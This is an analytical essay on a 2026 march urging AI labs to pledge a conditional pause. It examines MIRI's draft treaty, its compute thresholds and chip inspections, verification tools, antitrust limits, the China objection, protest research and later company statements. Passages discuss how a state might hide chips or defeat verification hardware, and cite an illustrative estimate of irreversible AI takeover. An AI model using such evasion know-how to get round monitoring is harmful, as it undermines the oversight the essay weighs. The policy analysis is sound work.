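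This version has serious practical problems. The author had no real way to confirm where someone works without the employer finding out. Researchers on H-1B visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and researchers at Chinese labs might face consequences beyond losing a job. A single lab with fewer than *N* signatures would also stop the pledge from taking effect, just as a single chief executive can block the marchers' version.

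One commenter suggested that progress might depend more on computing resources than on researchers. The author replied that labs were generally thought to still need their researchers, but agreed that a walkout might not be able to have a major impact for much longer. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, and as models take over more of the research, developers will be less able to slow it by leaving.

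## What a credible pause would require

The pledge is worth little unless each lab can tell whether its rivals have stopped. On the day of the march, Michaël Trazzi told reporters that one solution was to limit the computing power a company may use for training. Limiting chips makes sense because they are expensive and few companies can make them, whereas a new algorithm can be stored on a laptop.

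A limit still needs a specific threshold, inspectors and a way to deal with anyone who exceeds it. The organizers cite a draft treaty that covers all of this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Aaron Scher and three colleagues wrote it at MIRI. The institute's president, Nate Soares, spoke at the march. The treaty has fifteen articles, and MIRI's *Summary* compares it to the agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons.

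### The MIRI draft

Under the first article, each country would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone inside its borders from building it. Nobody knows how much more progress it would take to build superintelligence, so countries would also have to forbid work that brings it materially closer.

Scher and his colleagues propose two limits on training compute. Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need permission and inspectors would monitor the work. Below 10²², anyone could train a model without permission.

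The upper limit is low enough that it would have been illegal to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train another with that much computation. The pledge would hold the frontier roughly where it is, while the draft would keep new training runs well below it. Scher and his colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. They call their numbers best guesses and expect negotiators to change them.

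The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council could admit other countries with real influence over AI, but Scher and his colleagues want it small so that it can change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the checks, and the two countries would also each keep their own means of checking the other.

Both the United States and China would have to take part because neither could maintain a pause alone. The team estimates that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Other countries would therefore have to join. The team would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, pressure reluctant ones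 with sanctions, and deny chips to governments outside the agreement. Some governments would surely resent two countries deciding how much computing everyone else may do, but the team is rather confident that they would eventually accept it.

### Finding the chips and watching them

Inspectors would first have to find the AI chips that already exist. The draft combines sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, monitoring of power use, short-notice inspections and tips from whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them.

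Scher and his colleagues reject the simpler option of tracking only new chips and letting the old ones become obsolete, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The number is probably so small because even a hidden cluster of that size could easily break the lower limit of 10²² operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format that labs commonly use for training. At half that speed, 16 of them would reach the lower limit in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

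Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing, mainly whether a data center is training a new model or running a finished one for users, which is called inference. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips might do some of the monitoring and let owners use the chips more freely. Inspectors would also check that the medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research.

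Countries would respond to a violation first with diplomacy, then with sanctions. If these failed, they could disrupt the project by other means, and Scher's *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* includes destroying infrastructure among the possible measures. That threat might deter a violator, but it could also start a war if a country misinterpreted electricity records. This is presumably why the draft has a process for settling disputes first.

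Scher and his colleagues admit that their plan has serious drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and a government could abuse its new powers over data centers and researchers. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative may well be extinction. A reader who puts that risk at one in a thousand would probably find the plan excessive. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which a conference published in July 2026, Scher and his colleagues still wrote that the political will for the plan did not exist.

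### Which checks already exist

In *How to pace the US frontier* (July 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues that checking American companies would be much easier than checking a foreign state. The group thinks Washington could make American companies pause almost immediately, with very little preparation.

Its simplest method is to require labs to use their compute only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle, so that none goes to training. Auditors with the same access as a trusted employee would check that the customers were real and that the lab was not training on customers' data or buying AI-generated data from outside. A lab could still stockpile training data beforehand, and its engineers could go on making existing models cheaper to run. But auditors would only have to establish where the computing power went, not judge whether a piece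 of research was dangerous.

The group made its proposals assuming that the government would enforce them, but thought an agreement between companies might be enough for some. If so, labs that had made the pledge the marchers sought could use the same auditors without waiting for a treaty.

Outsiders have already worked inside a lab in this way. Evaluators from the research group METR had extensive access to Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Such redactions would be less of a problem for a pause, because METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and a rival mostly needs trustworthy confirmation that the training has stopped.

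Auditors are not enough to verify a pause between countries, because a state can hide whole buildings and tamper with equipment. The AI Futures Project wants engineers to develop stronger verification tools before anyone needs them.

| Method | What it could show | Where it stood in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors inside a lab | How the lab uses its compute, and what its unreleased models can do | Evaluators had done similar work at Anthropic, with the company's consent |
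| Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers | Hidden training or research | A government could begin without new technology |
| Sales records, power monitoring and short-notice inspections | Where the chips are | Familiar techniques; a worldwide register of AI chips was only a proposal |
| Cryptographic proofs and secure areas on a chip that certify what it ran | That a lab's records of its computing are true | Needed more development, and an owner might defeat them by tampering with the hardware |
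| Network taps, and refitting chips so they can only run finished models | That a data center is not training anything | Needed more development before rival states could rely on them |
| Tamper-resistant controls built into chips | What a chip is doing, with fewer inspections | Early research |

Without the methods in the lower half of the table, an international pause would be crude. The AI Futures Project expects that each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. Scher also questions whether some methods are feasible, particularly those for telling harmless from dangerous computing. Inspectors would not have to catch every cheat, and in the earlier payoff example one in three was enough. But nobody has yet tested these methods against a government determined to deceive inspectors.

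### When better algorithms shrink the limit

A compute limit also weakens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The MIRI draft uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. A more recent estimate, from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), is about sixfold a year.

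At that rate, training a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, two years from now. An inspector would then be looking for about 700 H100s instead of 26,000, assuming the chips ran at half speed for three months. In a little over two and a half years, the same model would fit under the draft's upper limit of 10²⁴. At the slower, threefold rate, that would take a little over four years.

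The starting point may also be lower than many people assumed. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan (2026) published some of Anthropic's training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

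The same day, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the scope of regulation. Since June, Anthropic had recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That is still ten times the limit in the MIRI draft.

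A day later, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking compute. The post was referring to the AI Futures Project's plan for an international deal, in which labs publish their algorithms because inspectors watch every data center big enough to use them. If a frontier model needs less compute, a secret project can use those published algorithms sooner. Another reader concluded that a pause could not last as long as the group had modeled.

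Vladimir Nesov, a regular writer on the subject, replied that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest. He supposed that one of Anthropic's top models, Fable 5.0, might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If this year's improvements had tripled efficiency, training it again would still take 10²⁶. These figures are an outsider's guesses, but his basic point is right. The news is worst for rules that start at 10²⁶, while a ban that starts at 10²⁴ would mainly need tightening sooner.

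After a model has learned to predict text, labs improve it in a second, trial-and-error stage called reinforcement learning. Kaplan's data show how much this stage can add. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests. Kaplan warned that a limit on the first stage alone would push labs to do more in the second. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by counting all the operations used in training. It does not cover gains from letting a finished model work longer on each answer, and Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that such gains could undermine their approach.

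### Whether a pause would slow the algorithms too

The sixfold figure comes from a period when labs kept training larger models, so progress might be slower under a pause. Researchers need chips for their experiments, and many improvements work properly only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If nobody could train above 10²⁴ operations, researchers would have trouble discovering such improvements and would gain less from those they found.

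Davidson asked whether AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone, and he guessed that scale made little difference to the answer, given how companies probably measure their progress. McCandlish also expects algorithms to improve faster as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. A pause that let the labs keep using their existing models as researchers would not prevent that acceleration. So the sixfold rate may be too pessimistic for a pause, but it would be reckless to assume that the gains would stop.

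For this reason the MIRI draft would restrict research as well as training. Scher and his colleagues fear both steady improvement and sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that chip limits would hardly matter.

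Countries would ban research that leads toward superintelligence or helps people evade inspection. They would exempt AI for particular uses, such as self-driving cars. The draft's precedents are the controls on nuclear and chemical weapons research. Scher and his colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work, so governments could interview them, protect those who report violations and use intelligence agencies to look for unreported ones.

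The ban on research is the least convincing part of the plan. Inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, and an improvement that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one. A ban would also require governments to monitor scientists who had done nothing wrong. Scher and his colleagues say they are "not excited" about it, but they have a strong argument for including it. Without some limit on research, the chip limits would have to keep falling until they covered home computers.

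The AI Futures Project would give researchers more freedom and restrict their tools instead. One of its options would let labs use AI for their own research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Another would reserve 70 percent of a lab's compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research that the lab must publish, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. The publication requirement would give labs little reason to pass off other research as safety work, because rivals could read the results. But these rules would only slow progress, so they could replace a research ban only if the pause were short enough for some improvement in models to be acceptable.

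### Whether rivals may lawfully agree to stop

Even if inspectors could verify a pause perfectly, the labs might break the law by agreeing to one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, but they treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. An agreement between competitors to limit output usually falls into this second group, and an agreement to stop developing new models looks a lot like one. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) therefore argues that a formal pause would carry a serious legal risk.

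Courts might reject safety as a defense even under the rule of reason. When a professional society of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, the Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thought judges might be more lenient about AI, because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and triple damages.

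The legal risk depends on how a pause works. If each lab decides for itself to stop, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, which Alaga and Schuett had suggested as a way to avoid the problem, are easier to defend than a direct agreement. Felstead was less confident in this approach than Alaga and Schuett were, because one company's test failure would still reduce another company's output. He also pointed out that a plaintiff would use the same commitments, notices and penalties that make a pause credible to prove that an agreement existed.

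This is a problem for the pledge, because the form of the marchers' demand that is safest for the companies is probably also the least likely to stop them. A chief executive who says what his company would do in some future situation has not obviously agreed to anything with anyone. But the most effective version, in which the pause starts when the last lab signs, looks much more like a contract.

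AI companies that agree to pause together could face lawsuits. In September 2026, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

Government backing could remove most of the problem. If a law required every frontier lab to stop at a certain point, the labs would be obeying the law, not conspiring. Felstead called this the cleanest solution and also the least likely in the near term. Congress could instead permit an agreement without requiring one. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would allow companies to agree to delay or limit AI training to reduce certain serious risks, including loss of human control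 and self-improvement that could lead to it.

Under the bill, the companies would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the planned restriction. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for safety. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a pause that seemed likely to increase the overall danger. Because the bill counts the development of threatening AI by certain foreign adversaries, including China, as one of the dangers, an attorney general could argue that a pause by American companies alone would increase the overall danger.

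*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. The Trump administration was hostile to the idea. In September the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

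Critics of big technology companies were also suspicious, and Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the request a ruse. The worry is reasonable, because a few rich companies that agree to stop together could also agree to keep others out. Not every lawyer thinks the companies need an exemption, though. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argued that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law was sufficient. But joint safety testing is much easier to defend than a joint halt, and a careful company would want clear permission before agreeing to a halt.

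### The China objection

The White House was also committed to the race that the marchers wanted to stop. In March 2026, the month of the march, it published an AI policy framework aimed at winning it. People who share this aim often object that if American labs stop, China will overtake them.

The organizers' reply is that their condition already covers Chinese labs, which answers the simple version of the objection.

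A stronger version of the objection assumes that China has agreed to a pause. Employees of American labs can talk to reporters, shareholders can sue, and courts can demand documents. A secret project at a Chinese military site would face much less of this scrutiny. The American labs would probably comply, but the US government would have to infer from power use and intelligence reports whether China had too. This would get harder every year, because better algorithms would let a hidden project be smaller. A mistake could be permanent. Scher and his colleagues themselves write that anyone who built a superintelligence that obeyed them might gain unrivaled economic and military power.

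MIRI answers that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence obey, so a country that cheated would endanger itself along with everyone else. If both governments believed this, neither would have much reason to cheat. But a government that thinks it can control the technology will be tempted, and an American president can't be sure which view China's leaders hold. The risk of cheating is therefore a good reason to insist on strict inspection before stopping, but a weaker reason to refuse to promise a pause that would begin only once such inspection was in place.

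The AI Futures Project doubts that racing protects the American lead as well as supporters of racing think. The group put that lead at about four to eight months in July 2026. But it estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies made much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms. American labs were also far from secure against foreign spies. If they raced to build a superhuman model, China might steal it almost immediately. A slower pace would give the labs time to improve their security.

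A year is not long, and the group used rough guesses to illustrate what the United States could do with it alone. In its example, AI development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. Careful regulation that still kept the country ahead of China might reduce this to around 40 percent. Because so much risk would remain, even people who favor acting first at home want an international agreement, which could provide years or decades of time.

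There is little evidence that China would accept a pause. Scher and his colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. The AI Futures Project suggests that China might follow an American slowdown because China also wants AI to develop safely, but it cites no Chinese official or policy as evidence. The MIRI team's plan starts with openness and confidence-building measures and works up gradually to the full agreement, so that before giving up anything important, each government could learn how much inspection the other would tolerate.

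## How the march was received, and whether such protests work

Most people who read about the march read a second-hand account. A reporter for the local station ABC7 quoted Michaël Trazzi, and over the next nine days news sites as far away as India drew on that report, on each other and on Trazzi's own posts. Some, but not all, of these sites mentioned that the marchers wanted each lab to pause only if the others did.

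### Press coverage

ABC7 spent less than half of its story about the march on the march itself. Campbell mentioned the conditional pause and quoted Trazzi twice, then turned to the White House's new framework for AI law. Ahmed Banafa of San Jose State University compared the framework to the law that protects social media companies from lawsuits over what their users post. State senator Scott Wiener accused the president of having no interest in smart AI policy. The framework mattered to every AI company in the country, so the emphasis was defensible, but the story didn't examine whether a lab should promise to pause, and Campbell quoted neither man on that question.

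The day before the march, SFist raised the sharpest questions in the local press. It complained that the organizers had not said what they wanted a pause to accomplish, and pointed out that every Chinese company would have to agree to one, which "seems impossible". Both points are fair, and the second at least addresses the organizers' actual demand.

Futurism wrote that the protesters wanted "a complete stop to AI development", but the march had asked for less. Guido Reichstadter, whom Futurism had interviewed during his hunger strike, does want a complete stop. The article later says the marchers asked Dario Amodei to commit to pausing, but doesn't mention the other labs. Futurism took its description of the marchers from Firstpost, an Indian news site, and its quotation from what Trazzi had told "local reporters".

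The most accurate summary came from exchange4media, an Indian trade site that covers advertising and media. It relied largely on Trazzi's posts, and one subheading read "A conditional pause, not a complete halt". But it dropped "I think" from his remark to ABC7 that once everyone agreed, "I think we can enforce this". Republic World, which had no interviews of its own, put a "halt" in its headline and a conditional pause in its text. When Mudgal condensed that article for a news app, he left out the condition.

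Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reversed the marchers' demand, reporting that they wanted companies to halt "unless all leading labs agree to pause simultaneously". Read literally, this wording requires a lab to stop alone and lets it start again once everyone has agreed to stop. Coinlive's *San Francisco Streets Become A Stage For AI Opposition* stated the condition correctly but misdated the march by a day.

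Several outlets covered the march alongside other subjects. Republic World added OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon and new AI agents from Chinese companies, while Futurism brought up the American military's use of Claude to pick targets. *Residents in San Francisco Protest Against the Frontier AI Race* (Asubonteng, 2026), written for the Human Rights Research Center, opened with the carbon emissions of data centers. It described the condition correctly but dated Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy to February 2026, more than two years too late.

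Transformer described AI-generated coverage that looked nothing like the real march. It pictured a pink-haired woman screaming into a megaphone in front of a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS".

None of the three companies immediately responded when the news site Decrypt asked for comment, and the reports by ABC7, Futurism, exchange4media and Republic World quote none of their employees. The lack of an immediate response to Decrypt shows little about what the companies' leaders thought, because the march took place on a Saturday and they had only until the article appeared to reply. It does show that they felt no need to have an answer ready, although the organizers had published their question in advance.

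### Reactions among people who worry about AI

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Astral Codex Ten has many readers in AI safety, announced the march in *Open Thread 424*. He called the demand reasonable but granted the critics' main point. He thought a mutual pause so unlikely that protests about it would "probably do more to raise awareness than be a coherent plan in themselves".

Shortly after the march, Scott Alexander published a satire, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A supporter proposes that the United States and China negotiate a pause that each can verify, and an opponent answers that America must not pause alone. The supporter explains again and suggests better objections, such as that China might refuse, or might agree and cheat, but gets the same answer each time. Alexander also sketches a plan in which the two countries would first build the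 means of verification. They would agree on a red line that starts the pause and on green lines, the methods of control they would need to see before ending it. He also argues that China has the stronger incentive to pause because it is behind.

Readers complained that he had made his opponents look stupid. He replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427* that good objections exist and deserve debate, but that the public argument was mostly stuck on the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral. Press coverage partly supports this, since within days several reports had dropped the condition that the pause be mutual. But "every" was an exaggeration, because SFist's short local preview had directly raised the problem of getting China to agree, and Mikhail Samin and Holden Karnofsky had both objected to the mutual version.

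Many people who share the marchers' fears work on something else. Trazzi once divided those who share these fears into three groups. Some try to make superintelligence safe because they believe nobody can stop the race. Others try to stop the race because they think safety is impossible while companies are racing, and a third group is unsure and wants both efforts to have enough money and people. He also described a quarrel over whether alignment research helps the labs justify continuing to race. These differences over strategy explain the march's lukewarm reception better than any disagreement about the danger does, since someone in the first group can agree with the entire pledge and still think a march is a waste of time.

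Even sympathizers can feel awkward among the other protesters. One writer, whose first protest was the London march in February, liked walking with people who did not want humanity to die but thought most of the speeches were poor. The writer planned to judge the day partly by whether journalists reported it as a protest about extinction. The San Francisco march did well by that standard, because most of the coverage included Trazzi's warning about extinction or loss of control.

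### Employees or governments

The organizers hope the protest will lead to a pause by influencing the labs' employees. In their view, a crowd outside the office gives employees who are already uneasy a reason to raise the subject at work. Some then press their leaders, who would find them hard to replace. Others may tell the public what the company knows about the dangers. Eventually, a chief executive finds it easier to make the pledge than to keep explaining why he won't.

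Each step is plausible, but there are many of them, and employees at several labs would have to act at about the same time. Trazzi himself had raised this problem, asking another forum member how sure anyone could be that safety researchers would coordinate at "crunch time" and that it would not be "only safety researchers at one lab".

*You Should Come to The AI Protest*, an appeal written before the next big march in July, makes the fullest case for lab employees joining the protests. It argues that politicians and the public will notice employees because, unlike the nurses and artists in the crowd, they can say that they understand the technology and are building it. Some employees fear looking like hypocrites, and the essay replies that the apparent hypocrisy is what makes them credible. Its answer to those who fear for their jobs is less complete. California law gives some protection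 to employees' political activity, but other terms of employment might make that protection useless, and the essay admits that there is some risk. It suggests using a small version of the pledge, in which ten colleagues agree to come on condition that the others do, so that the story is about employees and not about any one of them.

By the end of July, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios. So the march's organizers were right that many employees wanted the race to slow down. But the signatories appealed to the U.S. government, asking it to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Nothing in the petition shows that the march prompted it.

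The rival view is that the marchers should have put pressure on Washington instead, because a government can compel companies that refuse to join a pause and can negotiate with China. PauseAI wants companies to support a pause too, but it sees public protest mainly as a way to build a body of voters whom politicians cannot ignore. It says Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group at its Brussels conference in February and then asked for more public support. On this account, politicians have already heard the argument but lack a reason to take political risks for it.

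Pressing companies and pressing governments need not compete. David Krueger, who spoke at the march, described a sequence, quoted by Alexander, in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, and then the rest of the world. If Altman and Amodei had both promised to stop under a general agreement, a senator could no longer say that the industry would never accept one. But governments could also act first, since they don't need the companies' permission. Transformer argues for pressing companies first mostly because an international treaty looks out of reach for now. It adds that customers, workers, investors and voters have the most leverage over a large company. The marchers were appealing mainly to workers.

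Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, doubts that there should be a popular AI safety movement. His *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* describes three reasons people want one. Some think the public already cares about AI safety and needs a way to express it, some think the public ought to care and needs teaching, and some have concluded that quiet work with politicians has failed. He told Transformer that the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. His worry is hard to test in advance. Quiet work also has drawbacks. One of the main complaints among 17 prominent AI safety experts surveyed about the field's mistakes was that it was too insular.

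### What research on protest has found

The organizers' only evidence that pressure works was Demis Hassabis's answer at Davos. Researchers have studied protests more systematically, but rarely protests like this one.

*You Should Come to The AI Protest* ends with a reading list. Its author compiled the list with help from Claude, which is made by one of the companies on the July route. The best-known entry is *Why Civil Resistance Works*, in which Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. This supports keeping protests nonviolent, but it is weaker evidence for marching, because the study didn't compare nonviolent campaigns with lobbying or staying at home, and most of the campaigns aimed to bring down a government or drive out an occupier. The same research produced the "3.5 percent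 rule", which says that campaigns have nearly always won when at least 3.5 percent of the population actively took part. In the United States that would be about 12 million people.

Studies of public opinion come closer. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, looked for a "radical flank effect", in which a radical group raises or lowers support for a moderate one in the same movement. The polling company YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil activists spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The surveys covered climate policy and Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organization. The researchers found that the protest increased support for Friends of the Earth, and they also found some signs of polarization.

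Because the same people answered both surveys, a change in the answers cannot come from a different mix of respondents. But there was no comparison group. Everyone in Britain lived through the same week, so other climate news could also have moved opinion.

In another project, Social Change Lab had YouGov survey about 2,000 people at each of three points before, during and after disruptive climate protests, and found no loss of public support. But if each survey drew a fresh sample, chance alone could shift an answer by about three percentage points between surveys, so a loss smaller than that could have gone unnoticed.

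Experiments can separate the effect of a protest from that of other news, and their results are mixed. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that people identified less with extreme climate protesters and gave their group less support. But in the second of two experiments, extreme protests made people more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act than moderate ones did. This surprised one of the researchers because studies of other movements had found an "activist's dilemma", in which moderate protests get little attention, while extreme ones get attention but reduce support for the movement.

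Animal rights protests fit the older pattern better. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive protests worsened people's attitudes to animals in the short term and made them less willing to help. The group's other research suggests that this backlash does not last.

People disagree about how to read such results. *Explaining the Joke*, a LessWrong post defending an AI pause, argues that when people say they support a cause but can't stand the protesters' methods, the protesters have won the only approval that matters. A commenter replied that the approval may have existed before the protest and shrunk because of it, and cited the study "Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements". The commenter is right that someone's opinion after a protest cannot, by itself, show how the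 protest changed it.

Most of the measured effects are also small. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* measured how reading a single news article about such activism affected people's opinions in Britain, and found a weak average effect. Small effects might add up over hundreds of articles, or each might fade before the next article arrives, but the study could not show which. It also left out video and social media, where Trazzi's own account of the march appeared.

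None of this research is about AI. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab has asked donors to pay for experiments on AI messages, but testing which messages move people would not show how a march affects a company.

The radical flank result is the most relevant to San Francisco, where the marchers were the moderates. Stop AI's call for a permanent ban might make a conditional pause look mild. But Social Change Lab thought the effect might work best in large movements, where people can easily tell the radicals from the moderates. In the AI movement they evidently can't yet, since SFist had pictured the wrong group and Futurism attributed to the marchers a demand close to Stop AI's.

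The risk of confusion grew on April 10, three weeks after the march, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation. Transformer argued that a broad, organized movement gives angry people a better option than violence. That may be true, but the studies of road blockades offer little guidance on how an attempted arson affects the reputation of a peaceful group that shares the attacker's fears.

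### What the polls measure

The organizers' supporters often say that the public is on their side. *You Should Come to The AI Protest* claims that much of the public probably supports stopping the race and that most people are concerned about its speed. Dislike of AI is common. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which voters' net view of AI (positive minus negative opinions) was worse than their net view of ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency.

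People can dislike AI without supporting the pledge, though. According to Transformer, a 2025 poll for the group Seismic found that existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Someone who is angry about deepfakes or worried about their job may want tighter rules but have no opinion on frontier training runs. Support for a pause would also depend on how the question was worded. The same person might say yes to a pause "until AI is safe", no to a pause by American companies alone, and "don't know" to a promise that takes effect only if every major lab in the world agrees. Neither the NBC poll nor the Seismic poll measured support for any of these.

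*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) used survey data from five countries to study who might take part in a campaign. It identified two groups, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians", as especially open to messages about everyday harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and more likely to act on them. It concluded that campaigners should start from these concerns and let the resulting demand for regulation reduce the larger risks too. However, saying that one would join a campaign is much easier than joining it. Few of the marchers had needed such messages, since most already feared extinction.

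### Whether pressure makes labs look good or be good

Some AI safety researchers have argued since 2023 that successful protests could make things worse by making the labs care a great deal about what the public thinks of their safety. In their view, a company under public pressure does what looks safe, which may differ from what is safe. The best alignment research is technical and hard to explain, so it would lose out to work that impresses the public, and in the extreme case a safety team would become a public relations department. Governments might behave the same way. The researchers compare this to environmental policy, where public pressure led to bans on plastic straws and opposition to nuclear power.

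The same critics preferred a conditional pause to an unconditional one, although theirs would begin when a model failed a safety test. They expected a popular campaign to end up demanding an unconditional pause, because a message to the public can only be about five words long. The marchers kept the condition in their demand, contrary to that prediction, but coverage in Tech Newsday and Futurism within the week partly supported it.

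One reply is that labs already do this without help from protesters. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes existing concern about "safetywashing", in which a lab points to its safety research while building more powerful models at full speed. Felix De Simone of PauseAI's American branch told Transformer that the climate movement had learned not to let industry "set the narrative", after companies like Exxon lied about fossil fuels. If companies will manage their image anyway, keeping quiet only makes it easier for them.

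The objection is stronger against vague demands, such as "take safety seriously", because a company can satisfy the public by forming a new team and publishing a brochure. It is weaker against the question of whether a company would stop if everyone else did, since the company has to say yes or no, or visibly avoid answering. Even the critics allowed that outside pressure can help people negotiating inside, as long as the policy they want is clear. The pledge is clear enough, but the rules for checking it are not, and a crowd would have difficulty noticing if a company agreed to the pledge in public and then worked to weaken the inspections.

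## How the companies' later positions compare with the pledge

By mid-September, less than six months after the march, the heads of all three companies had publicly backed slowing AI development. The marchers had asked for more than that. They wanted a chief executive to commit to a full pause, rather than just make a forecast, on the sole condition that the other major labs pause too. Every later statement by the companies lacks at least one of these elements, most often the full pause.

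### Anthropic's article of June 4

Anthropic came closest to the pledge in *When AI builds itself*, its June article on recursive self-improvement. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that if there were systems for checking that labs had stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

The requirement for verification adds little to the marchers' condition, which also depends on some way of checking. The words "We expect" depart further from the pledge because they make the sentence a prediction, and a company that wrongly predicts its own behavior has broken no promise. Favaro and Clark also left open whether Anthropic would slow down or pause, so it could do what they expected by only slowing down, even if every rival halted. Neither is the chief executive, although they wrote as "we" on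 the company's website.

They acknowledged that the condition would be hard to meet, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and a lab that carried on in secret could take the lead. Someone would also have to decide what starts a pause, what ends it and who judges disputes, questions the marchers had also left open. Anthropic's in-house research institute would study the problem and "take actions" to help build the systems, though The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the company did not say which actions.

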